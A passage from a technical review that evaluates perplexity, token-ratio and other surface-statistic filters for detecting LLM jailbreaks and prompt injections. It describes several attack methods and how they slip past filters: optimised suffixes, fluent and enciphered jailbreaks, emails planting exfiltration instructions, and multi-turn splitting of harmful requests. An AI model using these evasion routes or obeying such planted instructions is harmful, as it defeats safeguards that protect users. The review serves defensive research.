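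The test set contained 359 prompts with real suffixes and about 26,000 harmless prompts. Nearly all the suffixed prompts had a perplexity above 400. If that threshold caught all 359, its score of 87.0% implies about 270 false alarms. Those would be 1% of the harmless prompts but more than 40% of the prompts flagged. Raising the threshold to 1,000 removes most of these false alarms but misses more attacks. The classifier missed four of the suffixed prompts, and its score of 99.1% implies at most one false alarm.

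The classifier was a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, a method called *gradient boosting*. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests, such as whether the perplexity is above 400 or whether the text has more than 30 tokens. Together, the trees can flag a long improbable text but pass a short one.

Length helps because many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short, and one odd token raises the average surprisal of a short text far more than that of a long one. If each ordinary token has a surprisal of 3 nats and a rare name has 15, a three-token text containing the name averages 7 nats, for a perplexity of about 1,100. A 40-token text containing the same name averages only 3.3 nats, for a perplexity of about 27. A long text needs many improbable tokens to exceed a threshold of 1,000, and a prompt with an optimised suffix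 has them.

Alon and Kamfonas could not compute a perplexity for some harmless one-word messages, such as "ok" or "433", because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict from.

The near-perfect score probably overstates how well the classifier would do elsewhere. The 1,407 prompts came from only 67 requests, with about 20 suffixes for each. Alon and Kamfonas don't mention keeping prompts for the same request together when they split the data, so the classifier may have trained on prompts very similar to those it was tested on. They also ran the search program with its default settings, so the classifier learned the typical length of that program's output. Only 4% of the harmless prompts were messages people had sent to a chatbot, and Alon and Kamfonas wished for data closer to real use.

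### Later tests

Later work also found that perplexity catches such suffixes when the attacker has not accounted for the filter. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, used the method of Jain and colleagues with Llama-2-7B as the reference model. With this filter, optimised suffixes succeeded in 3% of attempts on one of four target models and in 1% or fewer on the others. However, without a defence they succeeded in only 3% of attempts on Llama-2 and 4% on GPT-4, so the filter had few successful attacks to prevent on these two models.

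Even a very crude reference model can catch machine-generated gibberish. The filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* estimates each token's probability only from the token before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. It computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens, and its threshold lets 99.9% of ordinary prompts through. It blocked almost everything produced by two automated search methods that hadn't been adapted to it. The effective suffixes were full of neighbouring tokens that rarely or never occur together in real text, so a model can assign them a low probability without processing the meaning of a sentence.

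Pratap and colleagues reach a similar verdict in an audit that is otherwise unfavourable to perplexity filters. They say the detector works against the kind of attack it was built for and attribute its failures to its use against other kinds.

The 2023 results don't extend to all machine-generated suffixes, because newer search methods often aim for readable text. The benchmark of Alshaalan and Rodrigues contains 1,012 prompts with these suffixes, and only 200 come from the method tested in 2023 and its variants. For Llama-2-7B, whole-text perplexity had an AUROC of 46, where guessing gives 50. Half the prompts in the benchmark were attacks, so a filter that flagged every prompt would get an F1 score of 67%. The best windowed version of perplexity reached 74%, which is not far above that.

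These figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks, and they included noisy and multilingual text, so whole-text perplexity was bound to score poorly.

### How common is this kind of attack?

A filter that catches nearly every unreadable suffix is most useful if attackers often use such suffixes. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here counts how often they appear in real misuse, but several give indirect evidence that they account for a small part of that misuse.

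*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses. It reports, without giving counts, that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than optimised suffixes. It attributes this to the fact that searching for a suffix takes a lot of computation and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide, while simple techniques often work as well or better. Alon and Kamfonas needed about 45 minutes of processor time to find a suffix for each harmful request, whereas copying a role-play prompt from a forum takes seconds. Attackers can copy suffixes too, though, since a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another.

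*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) also says that deployed systems face threats beyond optimised suffixes, citing an earlier catalogue of role-play and similar prompts written by ordinary users.

Skilled attackers, too, seem to rely mainly on other methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used a range of techniques, including role-play, prompt injection and optimised suffixes. The collection was meant to cover a broad range of techniques, so its proportions don't reflect those of real misuse.

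The largest study of real conversations is by Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They collected 2.2 million chatbot conversations, classed about 110,000 of them as jailbreak attempts, and analysed a sample of about 104,000 from both groups. One of their measures was the average log-likelihood of a message under a small Gemma model, which is closely related to perplexity. They compared the groups using Cliff's delta, the chance that a random attempt scores higher than a random normal conversation minus the chance that it scores lower. A delta of 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The delta for log-likelihood was below 0.15 in absolute value, which they count as negligible.

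This result suggests that gibberish suffixes appeared in fewer than about 15% of the attempts. If a fifth of the attempts had contained suffixes less probable than nearly all normal messages, and the rest had resembled normal conversations, the delta would have been about 0.2. But Creo and colleagues identified attempts by whether a classifier rated the user's messages as toxic, so a politely worded harmful request with a suffix might count as normal, and an insult as a jailbreak attempt.

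*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise at Sapienza University of Rome in which 48 students each spent two hours trying to make an Italian model break its rules. Of the 1,364 conversations, 51 relied mainly on triggers that other researchers had already found by automated search. These succeeded in 24% of cases, the highest rate of any category. A filter that caught all 51 conversations and no others would have stopped about 4% of these attempts and 12 of the 185 successful attacks. The students had neither the time nor the resources to run a search themselves, so the exercise may understate what a determined attacker would do.

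## What happens when the harmful input is ordinary prose?

Unlike optimised suffixes, most jailbreaks that circulate on forums are ordinary prose written by people. A language model predicts them about as well as it predicts other prose, so a perplexity filter has no basis for flagging them, even if a reader would recognise the request as harmful within seconds.

### The human-written jailbreaks of 2023

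Alon and Kamfonas tested 79 jailbreaks written in ordinary prose alongside their machine-generated attacks. The 79 came from a public collection of prompts that supposedly worked on GPT-4. They had low perplexity, and on a plot of perplexity against length they lay among the ordinary prompts. The classifier, which used only those two numbers, missed all 23 in the test set.

A lack of training examples probably doesn't explain this. About half of the attack prompts went into the training data, which would have included around 40 human-written ones. If those had occupied a separate region of the plot, the classifier could have learned to flag it. But with only 23 test cases, the true recall could be as high as about 12%.

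Simple thresholds seem to have done no better. Including the human-written jailbreaks lowered the F2 score for a threshold of 400 from 87.0% to 83.3%, the drop that 23 extra misses would cause.

The classifier's F2 score fell only from 99.1% to 94.2%, because human-written jailbreaks made up 6% of the attacks in the test. Missing every one of them reduced recall from 98.9% to 92.9%. If they had made up 94% of the attacks, the classifier would have caught only about 6% of all attacks. The score is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier would work on a service where most attackers copy their prompts from a forum.

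### An audit in which the filter never fired

In a preprint of August 2026, Pratap and colleagues ran a larger test. They assembled 100 jailbreak prompts, writing some themselves and taking the rest from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers. The prompts used techniques such as role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and rewording. They sent the prompts to six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, all running on a local workstation without the moderation that a company would add to a hosted chatbot.

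Nobody had tuned the prompts to get past a perplexity filter, so the test represented attackers who didn't know about the filter. Pratap and colleagues also wrote down in advance what they expected to find if the main assumption behind each of the six defences in the audit failed. For perplexity, they predicted that attacks would have scores that overlapped with those of harmless prompts or were even lower, and that the filter would detect almost no attacks at any threshold.

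Testing 100 prompts on six models at five filter thresholds gave 3,000 records, and the filter flagged none of them. An automated judge labeled 346 of the records as complying with the harmful request, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

With a single reference model, the 3,000 records rest on only 100 perplexity scores, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would be. A prompt's perplexity doesn't depend on which model later answers it, and a prompt below the lowest threshold is also below the other four. No detections in 100 prompts would still put recall below about 3% for prompts like these.

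The prediction was also partly true by definition, because Pratap and colleagues call a prompt "semantic" only if its perplexity is ordinary. It is more informative that they could fill their collection from public sources without having to search for prompts that evade detection.

They go further and claim that the attacks scored below the average for harmless prompts, so that no threshold could catch them without blocking most harmless traffic. Nothing in the main text supports this. The study does not evaluate the filter on harmless traffic, reports no perplexity for any prompt, and does not name the reference model.

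The audit's thresholds are also puzzling. They are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, applied to windows of 10 tokens. They can hardly be perplexities, because many short stretches of normal English have a perplexity above 10. If they are logarithms, the lowest corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which would flag nearly everything. They might be multiples of some typical perplexity, but then one rare name could trigger the filter. If the name has 15 nats and the other nine tokens in the window average the usual 3, the window's perplexity is about 67, more than three times the usual 20, and the filter should fire at the two lowest thresholds.

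The prompts averaged nearly 400 tokens, so each contained dozens of windows. Under any of these readings, it is hard to explain why the filter flagged none of the 100 prompts. The audit doesn't report running a few optimised suffixes through the same filter, which would have shown whether it could flag anything. A fault in the set-up is therefore a real possibility.

The attack success rates raise a related question. A filter that never fires passes every prompt to the model unchanged, so the rates should be the same as without a filter, apart from chance. They were not:

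| Model | No defence | With the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 11.0% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 52.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 11.5% |

A filter can't have caused the rise for Gemma, because blocking prompts can only reduce the number of successful attacks. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. This randomness probably explains much of the variation in the table, so it would be a mistake to credit the filter with the lower average.

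Phi-4's fall from 24% to 11% is larger than chance usually produces with 100 prompts. A second rule may have caused it. Pratap and colleagues mention that 803 records, about 27%, "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without any perplexity above the threshold. They don't explain how this rule works or whether "filtered" means it blocked the prompts. If it did, the count of zero detections covers only the perplexity part of the filter, and the token-ratio rule may have stopped some attacks.

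Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so even a perfect filter would have had no jailbreaks to prevent on those models. Granite and Phi-4 accounted for 315 of the 346 successful jailbreaks.

The audit provides weak evidence for an exact detection rate and none about how harmless prompts compare. But its main finding agrees with the 2023 result and with Creo and colleagues' study of real conversations, where jailbreak attempts and normal messages had nearly the same range of log-likelihoods.

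### When harmless prompts have the higher perplexity

An earlier paper, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025), includes the missing comparison with harmless prompts. It proposes a detector based on how confident a model is in the first token of its reply. The paper compares this detector with other methods, including perplexity, on attacks against six models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families. The harmless prompts came from conversations with GPT-4, reasoning problems and a set of language-understanding tasks.

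The scores are AUROCs, where random guessing gives 50. A score below 50 means that harmless prompts usually have higher perplexity than harmful ones, so a perplexity filter would flag the harmless prompts first.

| Kind of attack | AUROC of perplexity across models |
|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 96 to 99 |
| Readable prompts from an automated search (AutoDAN) | 70 to 82 |
| Hand-written, using formats that safety training covers poorly | 68 to 69 |
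| Hand-written, setting safety against other instructions | 49 to 53 |
| Requests reworded by a language model (PAIR) | 11 to 32 |
| Enciphered requests in a fixed format (Cipher) | 0.7 to 2.7 |

Perplexity detected the optimised suffixes as well as the 2023 studies would suggest. It was also of some use against AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable but still somewhat unusual. However, on the smaller Llama 2 model, the threshold that caught 93% of these prompts also flagged 30% of the harmless ones.

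PAIR attacks tended to have lower perplexity than harmless prompts on all four models tested. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues report for the larger Llama 2 model, the filter flagged 0.7% of the attacks and 94% of the harmless prompts. In PAIR, one language model rewrites a request until another complies, so the filter was scoring text written by a language model. Holtzman and colleagues found that such text can be much more predictable than human writing. A polished request written by a model may well have lower perplexity than a question a user typed in a hurry.

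Cipher gave the most extreme reversal, which is surprising for enciphered text. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the fixed format of the prompts, which also include some hand-made examples. A long, regular introduction can keep the average low even when the request itself is in code.

The figures for hand-written attacks are averages over 28 templates whose scores varied widely. With the smaller Llama 2 model, 13 templates scored above 90 and seven scored below 2. Several of the high-scoring templates encode or respell the request. The lowest-scoring ones included templates meant to rule out the wording of a refusal.

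Such extreme scores probably occur because every prompt of one kind has the same template around a different request, which gives these prompts similar perplexities. The AUROC is then roughly the percentage of harmless prompts with a lower perplexity than the template. One well-known persona template scored 52, which puts it near the middle of the harmless prompts. A template that scores 0.7 is more predictable than about 99% of them. Some templates may score low partly because they have been widely copied, and widely copied text tends to have low perplexity.

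The 28 templates therefore amount to 28 data points, however many requests Chen and colleagues put into each. The average is near 50 because the filter caught nearly all the prompts built from some templates and almost none built from others, not because perplexity was uninformative about every template. An attacker who tries several templates from a public list is thus likely to find one that passes.

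Reversing the filter to flag low perplexity would raise an AUROC of 2 to 98, but the AUROC for optimised suffixes would fall from 96–99 to 1–4, and the persona template would go from 52 to 48. A typicality test, which flags both extremes, would still let the persona template through.

Whether a jailbreak has lower perplexity than the harmless prompts or falls among them also depends on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. Short questions tend to have higher perplexity than long passages of clean prose. Alon and Kamfonas's data included many such passages, and the human-written jailbreaks lay among the ordinary prompts. The reversal therefore depends on both the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts being compared, and it might not occur on a service with different users.

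### Instructions planted in an email

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes tests of prompt injection on Gemini 2.0 with invented private data. An email or calendar entry contained instructions to send information, such as the user's passport number, to the attacker. An attack counted as a success only if the model produced a correctly formed command that would have sent the right information.

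Three automated methods searched for instructions that worked. Google's team measured how often the results succeeded against each defence, first with attacks that took no account of it and then with attacks adapted to it. With the perplexity filter in place, the attack success rates were:

| Search method | Not adapted to the filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 65.4% | 75.0% |
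| Beam Search | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| TAP | 99.8% | 62.4% |

When attacks were not adapted to the defence, perplexity was the weakest of the eight defences tested against Beam Search and TAP, and the second weakest against Actor Critic. A simple warning to the model worked far better, limiting the three methods to attack success rates between 0.2% and 5.8%.

The filter's benefit is harder to judge because TAP's success rate without any defence ranged from 12% to 100%, depending on the type of private data and where the attacker hid the instructions. The filter had almost no benefit where TAP still succeeded 99.8% of the time, but the 65.4% rate might have been higher without it.

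The examples Google published help explain the result. Most are demands or offers in plain English, often with an urgent tone, that could pass for a pushy business email. One from Beam Search ends in a run of unrelated words and numbers, which should give it high perplexity. The filter may have missed such strings because a usable threshold has to let through the odd text found in ordinary emails.

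For Beam Search and TAP, the attacks adapted to the filter succeeded less often than the unadapted ones. Knowing about a defence can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker can always go back to the unadapted instructions. The lower figures probably reflect differences between search runs, or the difficulty of finding instructions that satisfy an additional condition. The higher rate in each row is therefore the safer one for judging the filter.

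These rates are for the model with one defence at a time. Google notes that Gemini as deployed has other safeguards, which also affect how often such attacks succeed.

### Requests spread over several turns

An attacker can also split a harmful request into a series of questions that a student or hobbyist might ask, then combine the answers. A filter that scores one message at a time would correctly pass all of them.

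Pratap and colleagues tested this technique with 6,000 conversations of four turns each. The models complied in 2,526 of them, or 42%. All six models complied in some conversations, including the four that had refused every attack sent as a single message. DeepSeek-R1's compliance rate rose from 0% with single messages to 76% with conversations, while OLMo 3.1's reached only 5%.

In this part of the audit, Pratap and colleagues tested a conversation monitor instead of the perplexity filter. After each turn, the monitor rated the whole conversation for harmfulness, using either keywords or a language model, and added up the evidence. Although it had access to much more information than a perplexity filter does, it raised an alarm in only 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks (12%). Earlier work on the same kind of monitor had reported a success rate of 93%. Pratap and colleagues attribute the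 difference to the earlier test conversations, whose individual steps were more suspicious.

The monitor also raised 523 alarms in conversations where the model did not comply, which the audit counts as false alarms. But all 6,000 conversations appear to have been attack attempts. If an alarm is correct whenever someone is attacking, as in Alon and Kamfonas's labelling, the monitor would have had no false alarms and caught 829 of 6,000 attacks, or 14%, so it missed the great majority under this labelling as well as the audit's.

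Giving a perplexity filter the earlier conversation as context would be unlikely to help. Previous questions and answers make a follow-up question on the same subject easier to predict, so including them would tend to lower its perplexity. An attacker who proceeds in small, natural steps would produce some of the most predictable messages.

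## Do other surface statistics do better?

Perplexity misses jailbreaks written in ordinary prose, and in tests by Chen and colleagues, enciphered requests had lower perplexity than nearly all harmless prompts. Developers have tried other statistics, some because they take less compute and some because they respond to different features of a text. Enciphered requests are easier to detect than jailbreaks in ordinary prose, because they are visible in the tokenizer's output.

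### Characters per token

Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from *byte-pair encoding*. The method starts with single bytes as tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats the process. For example, "t" and "h" might merge first, followed by "th" and "e". After tens of thousands of rounds, most common words have their own token.

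A cipher destroys these patterns. If every letter moves three places along the alphabet, "the" becomes "wkh", which hardly ever occurs in the collection, so the tokenizer has to build such strings from short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, illustrate this with a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the passage into 128 tokens, with an average of 4.8 characters each. It splits the enciphered version, which is the same length, into 294 tokens, with an average of 2.1. Their filter flags any text whose average number of characters per token falls below a threshold.

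To test it, they collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways, which produced about 100,000 texts. The encodings were binary digits, Base64, the three-place cipher, backwards text, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, all texts |
|---|---|---|
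| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |

Five in six of these texts were encoded, so a filter that flagged everything would have had an accuracy of 84%. The accuracy for each encoding is more informative. It was never below 99.1%, and with any one tokenizer it was exactly the same for four of the five encodings. The filter probably caught practically all the texts in those four encodings, and its errors were the same few plain prompts each time. If so, it flagged about 0.4% of plain prompts with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, 0.8% with those of GPT-4o and Qwen 3, and 1.2% with Gemma 3's. Accuracy was slightly lower only for reversed text, perhaps because it still contains some common letter combinations.

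Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same texts they used for scoring. This can't have inflated the results much, because they fitted only one number to 120,000 texts. A bigger uncertainty is that the plain prompts may not resemble what people send to a chatbot, which includes tables of figures, web addresses and pasted code.

The filter worked on prompts as short as about three tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest sliding a short window along a text to find a coded passage in plain text, and show an example with a five-token window. But short windows can also flag plain English. The opening "If I am to do" has five common words that normally take one token each. Counting the spaces, they average 2.6 characters per token, which is below all four thresholds.

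### Why the comparison with perplexity favours it

Zychlinski and Kainan also computed the perplexity of their texts with three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Plain and encoded texts overlapped in perplexity but separated clearly when characters per token was added as a second measure. Zychlinski and Kainan conclude that their filter is more accurate than perplexity and needs less computation. They support the accuracy claim with plots and don't report a detection rate for perplexity at any threshold.

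Still, perplexity probably does badly here, because after a long row of binary digits a model has only two plausible choices for the next digit. If each digit is a token, the perplexity will be close to 2, far below the 20 or so of ordinary English. Characters per token doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how common a string was in the text used to build the tokenizer, not on the text around the string.

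The claim about compute is easier to accept. A chatbot has to tokenize every input anyway, so the filter adds only one division. Computing perplexity requires running another language model, unless the defender can reuse the protected model's probabilities.

### Chinese, Arabic and a second tokenizer

Any threshold near 2.7 characters per token is unsuitable for Chinese. Many Chinese words are one or two characters long, so even an efficient tokenizer will often average fewer than 2.7 characters per token on ordinary Chinese text. Zychlinski and Kainan found that their filter did not reliably distinguish ordinary Chinese and Arabic from encoded English.

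Their remedy is to run a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which has few tokens for other scripts. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and GPT-2's tokenizer often splits these bytes between tokens. Decoding such a token by itself produces at least one symbol, even though the token holds only part of a character. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six GPT-2 tokens, so decoding them one at a time produces at least six symbols.

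The program adds up the lengths of the separately decoded tokens and divides by the length of the text:

ratio = Σ length(decode(t)) / length(text)

The sum runs over all tokens t. The ratio is exactly 1 for plain or encoded English and at least 2 for the Chinese greeting. A defender can apply the characters-per-token threshold only where the ratio is 1. This prevents false alarms on Chinese and Arabic, but the filter then doesn't check for enciphered Chinese or Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan leave out such attacks because they know of no solid evidence on how often they succeed.

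### Encoding is not harm

The texts that Zychlinski and Kainan wanted the filter to flag were mostly harmless. One of their seven sources contains instructions about the video game Dota 2, and another contains questions about science exhibits. Flagging a Dota question in Base64 counts as a correct alarm. Another source is a Meta test set for prompt injection, and the filter is counted as correct when it passes those prompts in plain English. Nobody sent the encoded texts to a chat model, so the test doesn't measure how many attacks the filter would prevent.

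Suppose that the filter flags all encoded inputs and 1% of plain ones, and that harmless inputs are almost never encoded. If 10% of harmful inputs are encoded, a flag multiplies the odds that an input is harmful by about 11. If only 1% are encoded, it multiplies the odds by about 2. In both cases, the filter misses 99% of harmful requests in plain English.

A filter based on characters per token may also pass optimised suffixes, which were not part of the test. The search programs that produce these suffixes choose tokens from a model's vocabulary, and many of those tokens are whole words, so a suffix can be gibberish and still have a normal number of characters per token.

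Both authors work for JFrog, a software security company, and the accuracy figures are their own. They have published the prompts and the code, so other researchers can check the results.

### Perplexity from a table of counts

Perplexity can be computed without a neural network. The filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* uses a table of counts from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and program code. It estimates the probability of token b after token a by dividing the count of the pair by the count of a.

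A pair that never occurs in the trillion tokens would have probability zero, and a single such pair would make the perplexity infinite. The filter avoids this by adding 1 to the count of every possible pair, a method called *Laplace smoothing*:

P(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + |V|)

Here C stands for a count and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, which is 32,000 for the Llama 2 tokenizer that the filter uses. A window of eight tokens contains seven neighbouring pairs, and the perplexity of the window is

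PPL = (Π 1/P(w_i | w_(i−1)))^(1/7)

with i running from 2 to 8. The filter rejects a text if the perplexity of any window reaches 38,276. The paper derives this threshold from held-out natural text, of which 99.9% passes.

The threshold is so high that a window has to be less probable than a random guess to trigger the filter, since guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 32,000. Some token pairs are that improbable. If token a occurs a million times in the collection and b never follows it, the smoothed probability of b after a is about one in a million. Its surprisal (negative log probability) is nearly 14 nats, compared with 10.4 for a random guess. If an ordinary pair has a surprisal of 6 nats, five of the seven pairs in a window have to be unseen pairs like this one before the filter rejects the text, so a run of gibberish can trigger it but one rare name can't.

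The paper gives several reasons for preferring counts, besides making scores comparable across chatbots. Anyone can look up which pair of tokens caused an alarm and whether it is common in, say, Reddit posts or program code. A lookup needs no graphics processor. Inputs can also be designed to mislead neural networks, which the paper lists as a drawback of using one as a filter.

Another reason is that an attacker's search takes much more computation if the filter uses the protected model's own perplexity. The paper argues that this creates a false sense of security, since an attack may fail in a test only because the researchers ran out of computing time. This makes sense for a paper whose main aim is a common set of rules for comparing attacks, but a company that only wants attacks to require more computation might reasonably disagree.

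On natural text, perplexities computed from the counts correlate well with those of Llama-2-7B, so this filter measures much the same thing with less computation. It shares the model-based filter's weakness against more readable attacks, and had little effect on three methods that produce them, including PAIR and AutoDAN. It rejects far more text in some languages than in others, and attackers who know about it can still succeed, though somewhat less often.

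### Two checks in NVIDIA's toolkit

Some released tools already use surface statistics. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, includes two statistical checks that compute perplexity with a large version of GPT-2. *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents them as a fast and cheap alternative to having a language model judge every input. The reference page, *Jailbreak Protection*, gives their thresholds and measured rates.

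One check looks for gibberish at the beginning or end of a text. It runs only on texts of more than 20 words and flags a text if either end has a perplexity above 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that the check caught 49 of 50 prompts made with Zou and colleagues' search method and flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts.

The result of 49 out of 50 was guaranteed, because the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts. The false positive rate is more informative, since NVIDIA didn't choose the threshold to fit the harmless prompts. The minimum length probably lowers that rate a lot, because it exempts the short texts that perplexity tends to flag wrongly.

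The other check divides the length of the text by its perplexity and flags high results. It therefore flags long texts with low perplexity, even though NVIDIA introduces the two checks by remarking that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity. If length is measured in characters, a 1,800-character prompt with a perplexity of 20 scores 90, just over the threshold of 89.79, while a 100-character question with the same perplexity scores 5.

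This is the only statistic here that could catch some of the hand-written jailbreaks that perplexity filters pass, because many of those jailbreaks are long role-play scripts in fluent English. NVIDIA tested it on prompts from AdvBench and two other collections that contain jailbreaks, and added 1,000 written instructions as further harmless examples. It caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of the harmless prompts. If one input in a thousand were a jailbreak, then out of 100,000 inputs it would catch about 31 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 7,400 harmless inputs.

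Changing the threshold would not help much:

| Score (length divided by perplexity) | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter score below | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Half score below | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Three quarters score below | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Highest | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

A threshold of 18.78 would catch between half and three quarters of the jailbreaks, but it would also flag a quarter of the harmless prompts. The highest score belongs to a harmless prompt, so any threshold that catches a jailbreak also flags at least one harmless prompt. NVIDIA examined the false alarms and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering, where long inputs are presumably rare.

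How fast the checks run also depends on the hardware. In the faster of NVIDIA's two set-ups, they averaged 115 milliseconds per prompt with a graphics processor but about two seconds without one.

As of October 2026, NVIDIA still documents both checks, but only one of the toolkit's two engines can run them. Both engines can run the toolkit's trained detector, which works from *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). If the server that runs the checks is down, the toolkit lets every request through and logs the failure without notifying the application.

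### LLM Guard's gibberish scanner

LLM Guard, a toolkit from the security company Protect AI, takes another approach to gibberish. Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner* describes a check for nonsensical English that relies on a trained model instead of a formula. The model is DistilBERT, a small language model, which Jindal (2021), in *Gibberish Detector*, trained to sort text into four classes:

- noise, in which even the separate words mean nothing
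- word salad, in which real words form no meaningful phrase
- mild gibberish, in which errors of grammar or word choice obscure the meaning
- clean text

Jindal reports 97.36% accuracy at sorting texts into these classes. That figure predates Zou and colleagues' suffixes by two years, and Protect AI gives no detection rate for attacks. The scanner would probably flag many unreadable suffixes as noise or word salad. But a harmful request in good English belongs in the clean class by definition, so even a perfectly accurate scanner would pass it. Protect AI warns that the scanner sometimes flags valid text as mild gibberish, and suggests raising the threshold or changing which classes count.

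LLM Guard is no longer maintained. Its last version dates from 19 May 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *llm-guard*, which also lists about 270,000 downloads in 30 days. Protect AI has since become part of Palo Alto Networks. Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on a competing vendor's blog, reports that the public code repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, confirms that the repository is archived and notes that people can still install the package, so the scanner still works.

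### Ratings of professionalism and relevance

Detectors that use any of these statistics miss harmful requests that are short, fluent and in plain English. A detector needs features that depend on a message's meaning to catch those. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise with patients simulated by a language model.

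Nguyen and colleagues had 158 conversations containing 2,302 student messages. Two people labelled each message as a jailbreak attempt or not, and six people rated it on four scales: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour, and how much it distracted from the exercise. An earlier detector on the platform had used human ratings like these directly as its input. Nguyen and colleagues automated the rating by training small language models to predict the average score on each scale. The best models explained 50% to 61% of the variation in the ratings, and ethical behaviour was the hardest to predict. A second program used the four predicted ratings to decide whether a message was a jailbreak attempt.

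For the final test they held out 11 whole conversations with 281 messages, so that messages from one conversation could not appear in both the training and the test data. The most accurate version, a set of decision trees called a *random forest*, was right on 90% of messages and had an F1 score of 78%. Its precision and recall imply the following counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts (61) | 50 | 11 |
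| Other messages (220) | 17 | 203 |

On the held-out conversations, the detector had a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of about 8%. Only about one message in five was a jailbreak attempt, so passing every message would have been right 78% of the time. The detector's F1 score was 91% in earlier tests on the training conversations, but those tests seem to have used equal numbers of jailbreak attempts and other messages. The smaller share of attempts accounts for much of the drop in F1 on the held-out conversations, since the false positive rate was nearly the same in both.

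The 82% recall is not directly comparable with perplexity's much lower recall on readable jailbreaks, because the tasks differ. Nguyen and colleagues count unprofessional and off-topic messages as jailbreak attempts, so a student chatting with the simulated patient about football could count as one. Medical relevance is a useful signal on a platform with a single subject, but it would be of little use on a general chatbot. The test set also has only 11 conversations, so a few unusual students could change the result considerably.

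The predicted ratings are also not surface statistics. A model can't judge whether a message is ethical or medically relevant from its form alone, so the detector is a content classifier whose intermediate ratings people can inspect. The last row of the table includes the detector for comparison.

| Statistic | What it separates from other text | Harmful inputs it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole text or windows | Unreadable optimised suffixes | Plain requests, fluent jailbreaks, some encoded text |
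| Counts of token pairs | Unreadable optimised suffixes | Plain requests, fluent jailbreaks |
| Perplexity of the beginning and end | Gibberish at either end of a longer text | Plain requests, fluent jailbreaks |
| Characters per token | Encoded English | Plain requests, fluent jailbreaks |
| Length divided by perplexity | Long, predictable prompts, including role-play scripts | Short requests, unreadable suffixes |
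| Gibberish classifier | Incoherent or ungrammatical English | Anything in good English |
| Predicted ratings of meaning | Unprofessional or off-topic messages in a clinical exercise | About one in five attempts in its own test |

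## Which harmless inputs get flagged?

A filter that catches harmful inputs also blocks some harmless ones. It makes this mistake more often for some users than others, depending on what they write about, how carefully they type and which language they use. Perplexity filters have a high error rate even on plain English instructions, which should be the easiest case.

Jain and colleagues ran both versions of their filter on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for chatbots. These are the shares that each version flagged:

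| Reference model | Whole text | 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
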